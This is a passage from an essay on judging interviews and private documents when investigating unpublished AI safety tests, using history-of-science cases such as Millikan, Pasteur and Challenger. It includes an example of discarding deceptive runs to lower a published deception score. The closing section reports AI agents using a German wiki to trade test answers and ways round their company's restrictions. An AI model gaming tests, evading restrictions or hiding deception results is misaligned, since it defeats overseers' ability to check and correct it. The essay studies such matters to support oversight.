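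Evaluators could help by publishing more counts, including how many redactions the company requested, how many of those the evaluators disputed, and how many claims they dropped to preserve the relationship. METR, for example, disclosed that its private report to OpenAI contained over 100 quotations and that OpenAI allowed 30. This reveals nothing confidential and gives readers some idea of how much they are missing.

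## How far can participants' memories be trusted?

The evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach read messages that AI agents had written only weeks earlier. Most people who study an unpublished test start later and have to ask participants what they remember. Historians of science have interviewed participants since the 1960s, and have sometimes found documents that show how accurate the memories were.

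### Interviewing the founders of quantum physics

From 1961 to 1964 Thomas Kuhn, a historian with a doctorate in physics, led a project to record the history of quantum physics while its creators were still alive. His team held over 200 interviews with about 100 people, including Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Paul Dirac, as Potters recounts in *Why would you expect me to remember that?* (2026).

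The interviewers prepared far more thoroughly than a journalist usually can. They compiled about 170 short biographies and spent one to four weeks on an outline of a physicist's work. They tried to send the outline at least a week before the first meeting. The American Philosophical Society's *Activities and Procedures*, a chapter of the project's 1967 report, explains that they needed to prepare this way because very few physicists could say much when simply asked about their experience. Perhaps twice, the team met someone with an almost photographic memory. Most of the others who talked freely had already told the story in lectures or articles, and the interviewers found it hard to get them past the familiar version. The most useful informants were often those who wrote back to say that the outline had reminded them of forgotten episodes.

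One risk of this method is that someone who reads an outline may later repeat its contents as a memory. A sensible precaution is to ask about an event and record the answer before showing the person any documents. The interviewer can then ask again and compare the two answers to see how much the documents contributed.

Even with this preparation, few of the physicists could explain how their ideas had developed. The report warns that memory is "a sieve and not a random one". Once physicists had a correct theory, they tended to forget their earlier, clumsier attempts. The interviewer sometimes knew more about a person's work than the person did.

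Bohr's interviews are the clearest example. The team suspected from his letters and part of a published paper that he had worked out a detailed quantum model of the atom before he saw the relevance of Balmer's formula, which gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Bohr called their questions "silly" and insisted that he could not have done significant work on such models without the formula. Documents found later showed that he had. Potters quotes Kuhn and his colleague John Heilbron, who wrote that tricks of memory like this were typical of the people they interviewed.

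Selective forgetting resembles publication bias. Safety testers are likely to remember a result that foreshadowed a scandal and forget a test that found nothing or that the team abandoned. A participant's statement that nobody ran a certain test is therefore weak evidence, especially if later events made the test seem pointless.

The same physicists spoke fluently about their schools, universities and colleagues, and the report recommends that similar projects build their interviews around people's lives from the start. An AI researcher could similarly ask a tester whom they worked with, who saw the results and what happened at the meeting. The answers will probably be more reliable than the tester's memory of the scores, and may lead the researcher to someone who still has them.

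Most of Kuhn's subjects were in their seventies or eighties and were discussing events more than forty years old. AI companies' staff usually have to remember only months or a few years, so they should have forgotten less. But people interviewed during a dispute know that their words could affect who wins. In 1975 the historian Charles Weiner created a collection at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to document the debate over genetic engineering while it was still going on. *A Controversy On Tape* (2025), which studies mythmaking in that debate, describes the approach as "history in the making".

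### Did Einstein know about Michelson's experiment?

In the 19th century, physicists thought that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether. If the Earth was moving through the ether, light should have taken a slightly different time to make a round trip along the direction of motion than across it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference by sending two halves of a beam along paths at right angles and comparing them. Their instrument was sensitive enough to detect the expected effect, about one part in 100 million, but they didn't find it.

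Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, made the ether unnecessary and the result of the Michelson-Morley experiment unsurprising. Textbooks often imply that the experiment led him to the theory. The physicist Robert Shankland visited Einstein in the early 1950s largely to find out whether this was true, and got different answers on different visits. Holton (1969) compared those answers with Einstein's other statements in *Einstein, Michelson, and the "Crucial" Experiment*. The table gives Einstein's main statements.

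| Date | Occasion | What Einstein said about the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| January 1931 | Speech at a dinner in California, with Michelson present | It stimulated ideas of other physicists, out of which special relativity developed |
| March 1942 | Letter to Michelson's biographer, Bernard Jaffe | It had considerable influence, in that it strengthened a conviction he already held |
| February 1950 | First conversation with Shankland | It came to his attention only after 1905 |
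| October 1952 | Later conversation with Shankland | He wasn't sure when he first heard of it, but he had been conscious of the result before 1905 |
| December 1952 | Written message for the centenary of Michelson's birth | He had read about it before 1905, and its influence was "rather indirect" |
| February 1954 | Letter to a historian, F. G. Davenport | He didn't remember whether he knew of it in 1905, and it played no decisive role |

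Holton first looked at Einstein's 1905 paper, which refers to unsuccessful attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether but doesn't identify them. Holton counted at least seven experiments Einstein could have meant, so the passage doesn't prove he had Michelson's in mind.

Holton then looked at what Einstein had read. Einstein told another biographer that before 1905 he knew an 1895 book by the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz. In it, Lorentz discusses Michelson's experiment over about five pages and explains the result by assuming that objects moving through the ether shrink by just enough to produce it. In *Thematic Origins of Scientific Thought* (1988), where he reprinted the essay, Holton concludes that the experiment affected Einstein mainly by making the existing theory look contrived. He also speculates that Einstein's work would have been the same if nobody had done the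 experiment.

More evidence has appeared since. In a September 1899 letter to Mileva Marić, his future wife, Einstein mentioned reading an article by the physicist Wilhelm Wien that describes Michelson and Morley's result. Einstein also discussed the experiment in a 1922 lecture in Kyoto, which survives in a Japanese account by Jun Ishiwara. In two early English translations, he seems to say that he knew of the experiment early and that it decisively influenced him, according to the Einstein Papers, the scholarly edition of his writings. Ryoichi Itagaki challenged those translations in 1999, rendering the crucial words as "I did not yet know this experiment well enough". The Einstein Papers list other translations that agree with him. The lecture is therefore poor evidence for the textbook story, because its support for that story depended on half a sentence translated from German into Japanese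 and then into English.

Einstein's first answer to Shankland is almost certainly wrong, because he had read at least one description of the experiment, and probably two, well before 1905. His reason for the answer was that he would otherwise have mentioned the experiment in his paper. This sounds more like an inference than a memory, and a poor one, since the paper cites no other publications. Such reasoning is worth listening for in any interview. A former employee who says "I must have seen the results, because I approved the launch" is inferring this from how approvals were supposed to work.

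It is harder to establish whether the experiment influenced Einstein. No document from the time settles the question, so Holton had to rely mostly on the structure of the 1905 paper and on Einstein's later statements. Those statements agree on this point much better than on the date. Someone investigating an AI incident would face the same difficulty. An access log can show that an executive opened a worrying evaluation two days before a launch, but only testimony is likely to show whether the evaluation affected the launch decision, and the executive may no longer know.

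### What to do with a mistaken memory

Lillian Hoddeson, a historian of physics who has written about the transistor and the first atomic bombs, discusses cases like these in *The Conflict of Memories and Documents* (2006). She thinks interviews are valuable if historians check them against records from the time. The Bohr and Einstein cases support her view because in each, documents corrected a sincere statement by the person who should have known best.

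Later documents need checking too. The physicist John Wheeler, who helped to set up the project, got the year of Bohr's last interview wrong within five years of the event. In his preface to the 1967 report, he wrote that the interview took place on Saturday, 17 November 1963, the day before Bohr died. But Bohr died in November 1962, and 17 November 1963 was a Sunday. The American Philosophical Society still has the wrong date on its website.

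Hoddeson's advice is hardest to follow when interviews matter most, because if a company never wrote up a test, there may be nothing to check the testers' memories against. A researcher can still ask for details that would appear in other records, such as the date of a meeting or the name of a model, and treat the account as provisional until one of them is confirmed.

Soraya de Chadarevian, a historian of molecular biology, argues in *Using Interviews to Write the History of Science* (1997) that the historian helps to make the source, because an interview doesn't exist until a historian asks for it. Kuhn's questions shaped his interview with the physicist James Franck in this way. Physicists often treat an experiment that Franck published with Gustav Hertz in 1914 as the first confirmation of Bohr's model of the atom, and Kuhn wanted to know when Franck had heard of the model. Franck replied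 that he had read Bohr's paper in 1916, while paralysed in a military hospital. Kuhn asked again about Bohr but, as Potters points out, never asked how a soldier in hospital got hold of the paper, or whether the war had affected Franck's research.

Historians disagree about what Kuhn wanted from the interviews. He published his theory of scientific revolutions in 1962, while they were under way, and Anke te Heesen argues that he intended them to test it. Potters, in *Sharpening Philosophical Concepts*, finds little evidence for this. If te Heesen is right, Kuhn may have followed up most eagerly on the answers that bore on his theory.

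An interviewee can also influence the interviewer. In *When Your Sources Talk Back*, Comfort describes how the geneticist Norton Zinder confronted him with a surprising interpretation of Barbara McClintock's science that proved robust. A researcher who had read only documents might never have considered it.

There is a good case for publishing an interviewer's questions along with the answers. If five former employees all mention pressure to release a model quickly, it matters whether they raised the subject or the interviewer did.

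Alessandro Portelli, an Italian oral historian, thinks mistaken memories can be worth studying for their own sake. His best-known example is how workers in Terni remembered the death of Luigi Trastulli, a young steelworker whom police killed there in March 1949 during a protest against Italy's decision to join NATO. Many of the workers Portelli interviewed decades later placed the death in 1953, during street fighting over mass layoffs at the steelworks. In *The Death of Luigi Trastulli* (1991), Portelli argues that forgetfulness alone doesn't explain the error. Failing to avenge the death had humiliated the workers, and the layoffs were the central event in their memory of those years. Moving the death to 1953 gave it a place in a fight that mattered more to them.

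Suppose employees remember discussing a chatbot's flattery on Slack before its release, but the messages show the discussion began a week later. Hoddeson would correct the date. Portelli would add that the employees had come to see the release as a case of ignored warnings, which might help explain why some later resigned.

These approaches are compatible, and Portelli's depends on Hoddeson's. He could tell that 1953 was the wrong date in the story about Trastulli only because other sources established the correct one. His approach also reveals more about the group that remembers an event than about the event itself, so it is of limited help to a researcher who wants to know what a test found.

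### Can accounts simply be added together?

The British sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay raised a more radical doubt in *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984). They interviewed biochemists who had argued for years about how cells turn energy from food into a usable form, and compared the interviews with the scientists' papers.

Gilbert and Mulkay found that the scientists had two ways of talking about their work. In papers, the scientists wrote as though their conclusions followed directly from the experiments, a style Gilbert and Mulkay call the empiricist repertoire. In interviews, the scientists also used a contingent repertoire, which explains what people believe by their personalities, training, friendships or ambitions. They tended to use the empiricist repertoire for views they considered correct and the contingent one for their opponents' mistakes. Since both sides did this,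 the same scientist could appear as a careful experimenter in one account and a stubborn man defending his reputation in another.

Gilbert and Mulkay think it is a mistake to try to solve this problem, as historians often do, by collecting more accounts and looking for what they have in common. If scientists produce different accounts for different occasions, agreement among the accounts may show only that the occasions were similar. They conclude that researchers should study how scientists construct their accounts instead of trying to combine them into a single history.

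Their observation fits Einstein well. In his early popular writings, he gave Michelson's experiment a prominent place because it helped readers understand why physicists should accept relativity. At the dinner in California, the physicist Robert Millikan introduced Michelson as the man who had laid the theory's experimental foundations, and everyone expected Einstein to agree. In letters to historians, Einstein gave the experiment a much smaller role.

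But Holton's use of these same statements is a good reply to the sceptical conclusion. He asked what each occasion encouraged Einstein to say and gave more weight to statements that went against that pressure, rather than counting or averaging them. At the dinner Einstein praised Michelson warmly but never said that the experiment had led him to relativity, though that would have been the obvious compliment. Jaffe's biography left out a sentence of the speech, which made it look more favourable to the textbook story. In the complete text, Einstein turns to general relativity before saying that "your work" had put the theory on a real basis, and then thanks the astronomers who had tested it.

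If accounts vary predictably with the occasion, historians can allow for this. A company's lawyer, a witness under oath and a former employee promoting a book face different pressures, so a claim they agree on is more credible than the same claim from three former employees promoting books.

The sceptics' position has a problem too, because they also rely on accounts of past events. Gilbert and Mulkay treat their transcripts as reliable evidence of what biochemists said in interviews, but a transcript is itself an account that somebody produced for a purpose. If they can learn about an interview from a transcript, historians can presumably learn about an experiment from a notebook and several people's recollections, though with less certainty.

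Comparing accounts from people with different interests works better for events than for motives. Three such people can help establish that a test took place in March, but they are much less useful for establishing why a manager cancelled it. Most of them were guessing at the time, and people are most likely to credit their own side with good evidence and the other side with bad character when they explain motives. Gilbert and Mulkay's warning therefore applies strongly to the interviews in which AI companies' staff explain why results went unpublished.

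### An official history in AI

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed the perceptron, an early neural network. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after mistakes. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons*, a book of mathematical proofs about what such machines can't do.

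A simple example is deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the threshold is 1. The machine has to output "yes" when either input is on alone, so each weight must be greater than 1. When both inputs are on, the total is then greater than 2, and the machine wrongly outputs "yes". No choice of weights avoids this. Adding a second layer of units does, but at the time there was no widely accepted way to train it.

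For years, AI researchers said that Minsky and Papert had proved neural networks were a dead end, and that the field had sensibly abandoned them. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran examined this story in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), using interviews with participants and published work.

Olazaran found that the proofs had left much more room for disagreement than the story suggests. Neural network researchers already knew that a single layer had serious limits, and many saw this as a reason to work on several layers. Minsky and Papert suspected that more layers wouldn't help, but they hadn't proved it. Some researchers continued to work on neural networks throughout the 1970s. But a rival approach, which programmed computers to manipulate symbols according to rules, had become established in the leading laboratories and had most of the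 funding. Its supporters benefited from the story that mathematics had settled the matter.

In the 1980s researchers popularised a practical method of training networks with several layers, and work on neural networks revived. Participants then began telling the story differently, although the proofs in *Perceptrons* had not changed. They now described the book as an unfair attack that had held the field back, and their main point became its narrow scope, which had received little attention before.

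The interviews were useful because the winners wrote a disproportionate share of the published record. Researchers who lose their funding publish less, and some leave the field. But Rosenblatt had died in 1971 and couldn't be interviewed. The interviews also took place after the revival of neural networks, when former supporters had good reason to say they had never believed the proofs were decisive. Papers from the 1960s are better evidence of what they thought at the time. Papert's admission in a 1988 essay that there had been some hostility behind the book is also strong evidence, because it didn't help his side.

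People could come to remember an AI safety test in a similar way. If a company stops using a test and its staff later say it was uninformative, a researcher should find out whether anyone had shown this or whether the test's supporters had merely lost an argument over computing power. The researcher should ask those who wanted to keep using the test, who may have left the company.

### Who doubts a test most?

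In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie examines how engineers made nuclear missiles accurate and how anyone could know that they were. The American military tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California at a target area in the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic towards the Soviet Union. None had ever flown that route, so the accuracy figures depended on assumptions about how well results from the Pacific route applied to the Arctic one.

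MacKenzie noticed that people's confidence in the figures varied with their distance from the work. Engineers and scientists who helped produce the figures knew about the assumptions and expressed some doubt. Officers and officials who were committed to the missiles but only used the figures expressed much less doubt. People further away, such as supporters of bombers and critics of the whole nuclear programme, expressed the most. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty among committed users the certainty trough.

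The pattern can help researchers choose whom to interview. Suppose 20 people in a company know about a safety test. Four of them ran it, and three of those four doubt that it can detect a dangerous model. The other 16 use the results in policy, management or public relations, and two of them have doubts. A researcher who interviews all 20 will find that 25% have doubts and might conclude that the test is widely trusted, even though 75% of the people who ran it doubt it.

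Researchers should report answers from people who built a test separately from answers from people who relied on it. They should also be wary of interviewing mostly senior staff, who are easier to find and used to speaking in public but often learn about a test from a summary. An outside critic may be right to doubt a test but will seldom know which of its assumptions is weak.

The trough is a rough sketch based on one technology, and it doesn't fit every field. Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist, spent several years among climate modellers in the 1990s. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), she reports that some of them were less critical of their models than scientists who worked with weather observations. The modellers had spent years on their models, and their careers depended on them. She also found it hard to separate producers from users, since a modeller may build one part of a model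 and take the rest on trust.

Both problems arise in AI. An evaluator who has spent a year designing a test may be attached to it. The same evaluator may have borrowed the test's questions from another group and used a colleague's grading program, which makes them a producer of one part and a user of the others. It is better to ask who made each component than to rely on job titles.

People also express different amounts of doubt in different settings. When OpenAI was criticized for testing GPT-4o in only a week, a member of the team that ran the tests told the Washington Post that the time had been sufficient. On MacKenzie's graph, someone that close to the work would be among the more doubtful, but this person was defending the team's work to a newspaper and might have said more about the tests' weaknesses to another evaluator. An interviewer can sometimes learn about such weaknesses by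 asking what the team would change if it ran the test again, because the question calls for a technical answer rather than an overall judgment.

Finally, people who build an instrument learn its faults in detail, including many that don't affect the result, so the people who doubt a test most aren't necessarily right about it. If an evaluator says a test is unreliable, it helps to ask whether the fault would make a dangerous model look safe or a safe one look dangerous, and how often the team saw that happen.

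## How far can private documents be trusted?

Documents could correct Bohr and Einstein because people wrote them at the time, for purposes other than answering a historian's questions. Treating private documents as the truth behind public statements worked well for the tobacco companies' papers, but it can fail elsewhere. People who write notebooks and internal memos leave out whatever they take for granted, and experts who agree on every word of a document can still disagree about whether it records misconduct.

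### Millikan's missing drops

In 1913 the American physicist Robert Millikan published a measurement of the electron's charge that helped win him a Nobel Prize. He sprayed oil drops between two metal plates, timed a drop as it fell, and timed it again as a voltage pulled it back up. He calculated the drop's charge from the two speeds and found that the charge was always a whole-number multiple of one smallest unit, which he took to be the charge of a single electron.

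Millikan's paper gives results for 58 drops. He wrote, in italics, that "this is not a selected group of drops" and that it represented every drop he had experimented on during 60 consecutive days. Holton (1998, first published 1978) compared the paper with two surviving notebooks from October 1911 to April 1912 and counted about 140 runs in them. Millikan's remarks next to his figures, such as "Publish this Beautiful one", "Very low Something wrong" and "Error high will not use", suggest that he kept the results he liked.

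The selection mattered because Felix Ehrenhaft, a physicist in Vienna, was reporting charges much smaller than Millikan's unit. Holton shows how Ehrenhaft could have used one of the runs Millikan discarded. Each run gave Millikan two estimates of the unit, one from the drop's total charge and one from the changes in its charge as it picked up ions from the air. In one run in March 1912, the two estimates agreed to about 0.1%, and he marked the run for publication. In the next run they differed by about 1%, and he left that run out. He had assumed that the drop in that run carried 11, 13 and 14 units at different times. If it had carried 10.9, 12.9 and 13.9 units instead, the estimates would agree almost exactly, and the run would suggest that charge comes in tenths of Millikan's unit.

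Holton doesn't accuse Millikan of fraud. He thinks scientists doing difficult new work need what he calls a suspension of disbelief, which means putting off judgement on results that seem to refute a promising idea. In this experiment, two drops could stick together, dust could drift in, or the battery could run down, and Millikan noted such problems as he went. Ehrenhaft's group seems to have used all its readings, good and bad, and reached the wrong conclusion. Millikan could also give up a belief when his data contradicted it. He spent years expecting to refute Einstein's equation for how light knocks electrons out of metal, and ended up confirming it.

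Millikan had been more open three years earlier, in 1910. In his first major paper he graded his observations with stars, and in another paper that year he said which drops he had left out of his average. Ehrenhaft reanalysed the data from the first paper, treating each observation separately, and got a wide spread of charges, which he used against Millikan. Millikan may have learned from this to keep his judgements about data to himself.

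Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, used Millikan's notebooks to recalculate the electron's charge with various sets of the omitted drops included. *Flirting with Fraud* (Allchin, 1992) explains that the value hardly changed. The omissions mainly made the measurement look more precise than it was. Franklin also found that Millikan had thrown out results that favoured his expectations as well as results that didn't.

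Franklin counts 175 drops, more than Holton does, so even the number of experiments in a notebook depends on what the reader counts as one. Millikan made the first 68 observations while he was probably still getting the apparatus to work, before the earliest published drop on 13 February 1912. The other 107 drops span about nine weeks, close to the 60 days he mentioned. The fair comparison is therefore 58 published drops out of 107, which leaves 49 to explain. According to Allchin, Millikan left out 12 drops because they required an uncertain correction to the formula for air resistance. In some other cases he never calculated the charge, so he can't have rejected those drops for giving the wrong answer.

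Omitting one of the last drops is harder to defend. On 16 April Millikan wrote that the drop was fine for showing his methods and marked it for publication, but he later added "Won't work" without saying why. The drop had produced an anomalous value. Physicists have since learned that his method is unreliable for drops with such a high total charge, so he was right to exclude it, but he probably did so because the answer looked wrong. Franklin's recalculation is good evidence that the omissions did little harm, but it doesn't explain why Millikan made them, because he doesn't seem to have done such a calculation himself.

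The American physicist David Goodstein defended the sentence about the 60 days. In *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan* (2000), he points out that it comes in a discussion of the correction for air resistance, and that Millikan had already described the 58 as the drops with "complete series of observations". On this reading, Millikan meant only that he had used every drop with a complete record. This is a reasonable defence of Millikan's paper, but it works less well for his 1917 book, where he repeated the claim and added "no single one being omitted". Millikan's sentence was misleading, but he doesn't seem to have rigged the measurement.

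The largest error in Millikan's measurement came mainly from using too low a figure for the viscosity of air. His value was about 0.6% below the modern one, roughly three times the uncertainty he stated. The omitted drops had little to do with this error, so a critic who looked only for suppressed data would have missed it.

Historians can criticise Millikan's private choices because he kept his notebooks, which anyone can now read online in Caltech Archives' *Robert A. Millikan Oil Drop Experiment Notebooks*. The notebooks of Ehrenhaft's group are lost. Similarly, an AI company that keeps full records of its tests gives critics more material than one that deletes them, and a researcher comparing the two companies should allow for this.

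### Pasteur's vaccines

The French chemist Louis Pasteur asked his family never to make his laboratory notebooks public. They are now in the national library in Paris, according to Times Higher Education's *The legend of Pasteur turns sour* (1995). In *The Private Science of Louis Pasteur* (1995), the historian Gerald Geison compared the notebooks with Pasteur's public claims and found differences in two famous cases.

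In 1881 a group of vets challenged Pasteur to a public trial of his vaccine against anthrax, which was killing French livestock. At Pouilly-le-Fort, his team vaccinated 24 sheep and left another 24 unvaccinated, then injected all of them with anthrax. Two days later every unvaccinated sheep was dead. One of the vaccinated sheep died the next day, and the rest stayed healthy. Pasteur had announced a vaccine made by weakening the bacteria with air, but Geison found that the team had used one that Pasteur's assistant Charles Chamberland had weakened with a chemical, potassium bichromate. A competitor, Jean-Joseph Henri Toussaint, had already tried a vaccine treated with a different chemical, carbolic acid. Geison wrote that Pasteur had "actively misrepresented" what he used.

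Max Perutz, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, attacked the book in The New York Review of Books in December 1995. He accepted that the team had used bichromate, but argued that Pasteur had deceived nobody, because air and bichromate both work by oxidation and Pasteur had never claimed in public that the trial vaccine was made with air. Perutz added that Pasteur owed nothing to Toussaint, because the carbolic acid Toussaint used kills bacteria, whereas bichromate had left them alive.

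Geison replied in The New York Review of Books the following April. He wrote that Perutz had directly challenged him on only one matter of fact, the remark about carbolic acid, and that Perutz was wrong because the effect depends on the concentration. Their other disagreements were about ethics, historical method and the nature of scientific knowledge. Perutz conceded that bacteria could survive a weak enough solution, but argued that they would still be too dangerous to use in a vaccine.

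Both men were partly arguing about chemistry as people understand it today. William Summers, a scientist at Yale who defended Geison in The New York Review of Books in 1997, thought Pasteur's own beliefs mattered more. He said people at the time thought of bichromate as an antiseptic, quite unlike air. Perutz replied that chemists already knew it was an oxidant, and Geison's own book had allowed that Pasteur may have thought of it that way.

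The notebooks show which vaccine the team used. The two sides couldn't resolve another factual question, what Pasteur thought bichromate did. Whether he deceived people depends on the standards of the time, especially how much scientists expected one another to disclose about a public demonstration. Perutz's point about oxidation doesn't fully answer the charge, because the vets had come to test the method Pasteur had announced and would probably have wanted to know that he had used another, even if it worked in a similar way.

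The other case is from July 1885, when Pasteur gave a new rabies vaccine to Joseph Meister, a nine-year-old boy whom a dog had bitten 14 times. Geison judged the decision ethically dubious by the standards of the time, because the evidence from animals was ambiguous. In The New York Review of Books, Perutz replied that Pasteur had begun testing the same order of injections on dogs 40 days earlier. None of the dogs had developed rabies, even 27 days after their last injection. Perutz thought it would have been heartless to refuse the boy.

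Some of this dispute is again about facts. Perutz wrote in his exchange with Geison that hay, straw and wood in the dog's stomach left no doubt that it was rabid. But he had acknowledged in his review that nobody in Pasteur's day could be sure whether a suspected dog had the disease. Geison is right that nobody can know whether the vaccine saved Meister, since the boy might never have developed rabies without it.

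Meister's survival doesn't show whether Pasteur had enough evidence to try a dangerous treatment on a child. The notebooks help to show what he knew on the day, but to learn what his contemporaries considered acceptable, a historian has to look at what other doctors did and wrote. Two physicians supported the treatment, while others accused Pasteur of using a vaccine he hadn't tested enough. Similarly, a researcher studying an AI company's decision to launch a model in 2024 should compare the company's tests with what evaluators expected that year, and will probably find that the evaluators disagreed too.

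### Reading NASA's papers in order

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had leaked through. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned that the rings might not seal in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers reversed it. Many people concluded that the managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

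The sociologist Diane Vaughan started with much the same suspicion, but changed her mind after working through NASA's archived papers and transcripts of government investigators' interviews for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). One reason was that she learned what NASA meant by "waiver". In 1985 NASA had placed a "launch constraint" on the booster joint because of damage to the O-rings, and a manager waived it before each later flight. A launch constraint required staff to deal with a problem formally before the next flight, and the rules allowed a waiver if they gave a technical reason for flying. The manager had therefore followed the procedure, although to an outsider the waivers look like repeated violations of a ban. "Acceptable risk" was likewise a standard engineering category that NASA applied to many parts of the shuttle, though the phrase sounds callous.

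The order of the documents also mattered. The engineers originally expected no damage to the O-rings. When they found some after an early flight, they analysed it, ran tests, and concluded that the joint had enough margin to be safe. They then treated damage of that size as normal. When slightly worse damage appeared, they compared it with the earlier damage and accepted it too. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. After the accident, people picked out the most alarming memos and read them one after another. The engineers had received them months apart, among many reassuring analyses, and some of the people who wrote warnings had also supported further flights.

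Vaughan makes a persuasive case that managers weren't hiding years of obvious violations. But her method of adopting the staff's own terms could lead a historian to adopt their excuses too. If an organisation requires a written reason for every risk it accepts, its files will be full of reasons, whether or not the staff believed them. Vaughan partly guards against this by using interviews. She doesn't deny that the schedule put pressure on people, but argues that they had come to see it as an ordinary part of the job.

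The evidence is also thinner for the evening before the launch than for the preceding years. Nobody recorded the conference call in which Thiokol changed its advice, so Vaughan had to reconstruct it from charts, notes and later testimony. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who opposed the launch, always maintained that managers had pressed Thiokol into agreeing, which could be true even if Vaughan is right about the earlier years.

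### Why organisations under-record their failures

Vaughan had an unusual advantage because NASA kept extensive written records and a presidential commission had made much of that material public. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, had a harder task in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He wanted to know how often the American military had nearly had an accident with nuclear weapons, but the official accounts omitted many of the incidents he eventually found in declassified files and interviews.

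On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was probably a bear. He set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, and pilots ran to fighter planes armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway and flashing his lights.

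Sagan explains the gaps in the official accounts by people's incentives, without assuming a conspiracy. People who report their own mistakes may be punished for them. A commander who reports ten incidents looks worse than one who reports two, even if the second just asks fewer questions. Senior officers who have assured politicians that the weapons are safe would rather describe a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked. Secrecy then prevents other units from learning what happened.

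These losses compound as reports move up an organisation. If staff at each of three levels pass on 60% of the near misses they hear about, only 22% reach headquarters. The people there will think near misses are rare, and may treat the next one as a fluke not worth recording. A short incident file can therefore come from a safe organisation or from one where people have stopped reporting. Researchers need other evidence to tell these apart, such as repair records or interviews with junior staff.

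Sagan's cases are a minimum, since he could find only incidents that someone had recorded or remembered. It is also hard to say how dangerous each one was. The pilots at Volk Field never took off, and if they had, others might still have called them back. Someone with more faith in the military's safeguards could see the episode as a success for those safeguards. Sagan would reply that a safety system shouldn't depend on an officer reaching the runway in time.

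### Secret files and unwritten knowledge

Sagan could read only the files that officials had declassified. In *Removing Knowledge* (2004), the historian of science Peter Galison tried to estimate how much stays secret. American officials reported about 33 million decisions to classify a document in 2001. If each document had ten pages, that would be 330 million new classified pages, more than five times the roughly 60 million pages that Harvard's libraries added in a year.

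This estimate is rough because ten pages is a guess, many classified documents repeat one another, and a page of routine messages usually contains less knowledge than a page of a book. But it should worry anyone who feels well informed after reading every declassified file on a subject, because those files may be a small part of the whole, and officials chose which part to release.

Even someone who could read every private document would miss some of the staff's tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American designers of nuclear weapons for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers used computer programs to predict how a weapon would behave, but they explained that the programs simplified the physics. A new designer needed years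 of work alongside experienced colleagues to learn when to trust the results. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a generation of designers retired without training successors, their country could lose part of its ability to make the weapons, even with all the documents intact.

The designers had an interest in saying that only experience produces good judgement, because the United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and the claim helped defend their jobs and the case for more tests. Some independent evidence supports them. Soviet scientists got a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb from spies in 1945, but still took four years to explode a copy.

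A later episode is even better evidence. In the 2000s, the American government needed to make more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that it used in some warheads. It had kept few records of the process, and most of the people who knew it had left. When engineers recreated the process, the material came out wrong. They discovered that the original version had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, and that a modern cleaning step removed this impurity. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written that down or mentioned it in an interview.

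Evaluators of AI systems have tacit knowledge too. Someone who has watched hundreds of runs may be able to tell whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because a tool was broken. Another team without that knowledge could follow the written instructions exactly and get a lower score. A researcher who later found both results in a company's files might wrongly think the model had become safer.

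### Questions to ask of an AI company's papers

Suppose a journalist obtains a message from inside an AI company that reads "Deception score too high on run 12, dropping it." The message is about as ambiguous as Millikan's "Error high will not use", even though it looks like a confession.

When a private message reports a decision about a test without explaining it, the reader should first find out who wrote the message. An engineer who ran the test would know whether the equipment had failed, while a manager might be passing on the decision without knowing the reason. The intended audience matters as much. A colleague who had spent the morning fixing the program that scores the answers would not have needed an explanation. The lack of one is much more suspicious in a message to a committee deciding whether to release the model. Messages written for lawyers or regulators tend to be fuller,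 but the people writing them have also had more reason to choose their words carefully.

The reader also needs to compare run 12 with the others to learn what was routine, because most testers discard some runs, just as NASA waived some constraints. Suppose the company made 100 runs, the model deceived the testers in 20 of them, and the engineer discarded 25 for technical faults. If the faults had nothing to do with deception, about 5 of the discarded runs should be deceptive, and the rate among the remaining 75 will still be about 20%. If 18 of the discarded runs are deceptive, only 2 are left, and the published rate falls to under 3%.

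Such a lopsided pattern would be hard to explain by chance, but it wouldn't prove that the engineer was hiding something. A broken scoring program might label honest answers as deceptive, in which case discarding those runs would be correct. The best check is whether the engineer recorded the fault before seeing the score. If the logs show that the fault was recorded only afterwards, somebody should repair the program and score the same answers again.

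Finally, some of the relevant context may never have been written down. The company may have had an unwritten rule about which faults invalidate a run, or the engineer may have settled the matter in a conversation. If the engineer is willing to talk, the reader can ask what the recipient of the message already knew.

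## How are conflicting sources weighed in a real case?

In May and June 2026, OpenAI's AI agents used DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, as a message board to trade test answers and advice on getting round the company's restrictions. OpenAI published nothing about this until outsiders found the messages. On 4 September four researchers released a report on them, and Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

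The evidence includes edit histories, server logs, letters to and from Congress, anonymous insiders and company statements. Some of it conflicts.

### What happened when

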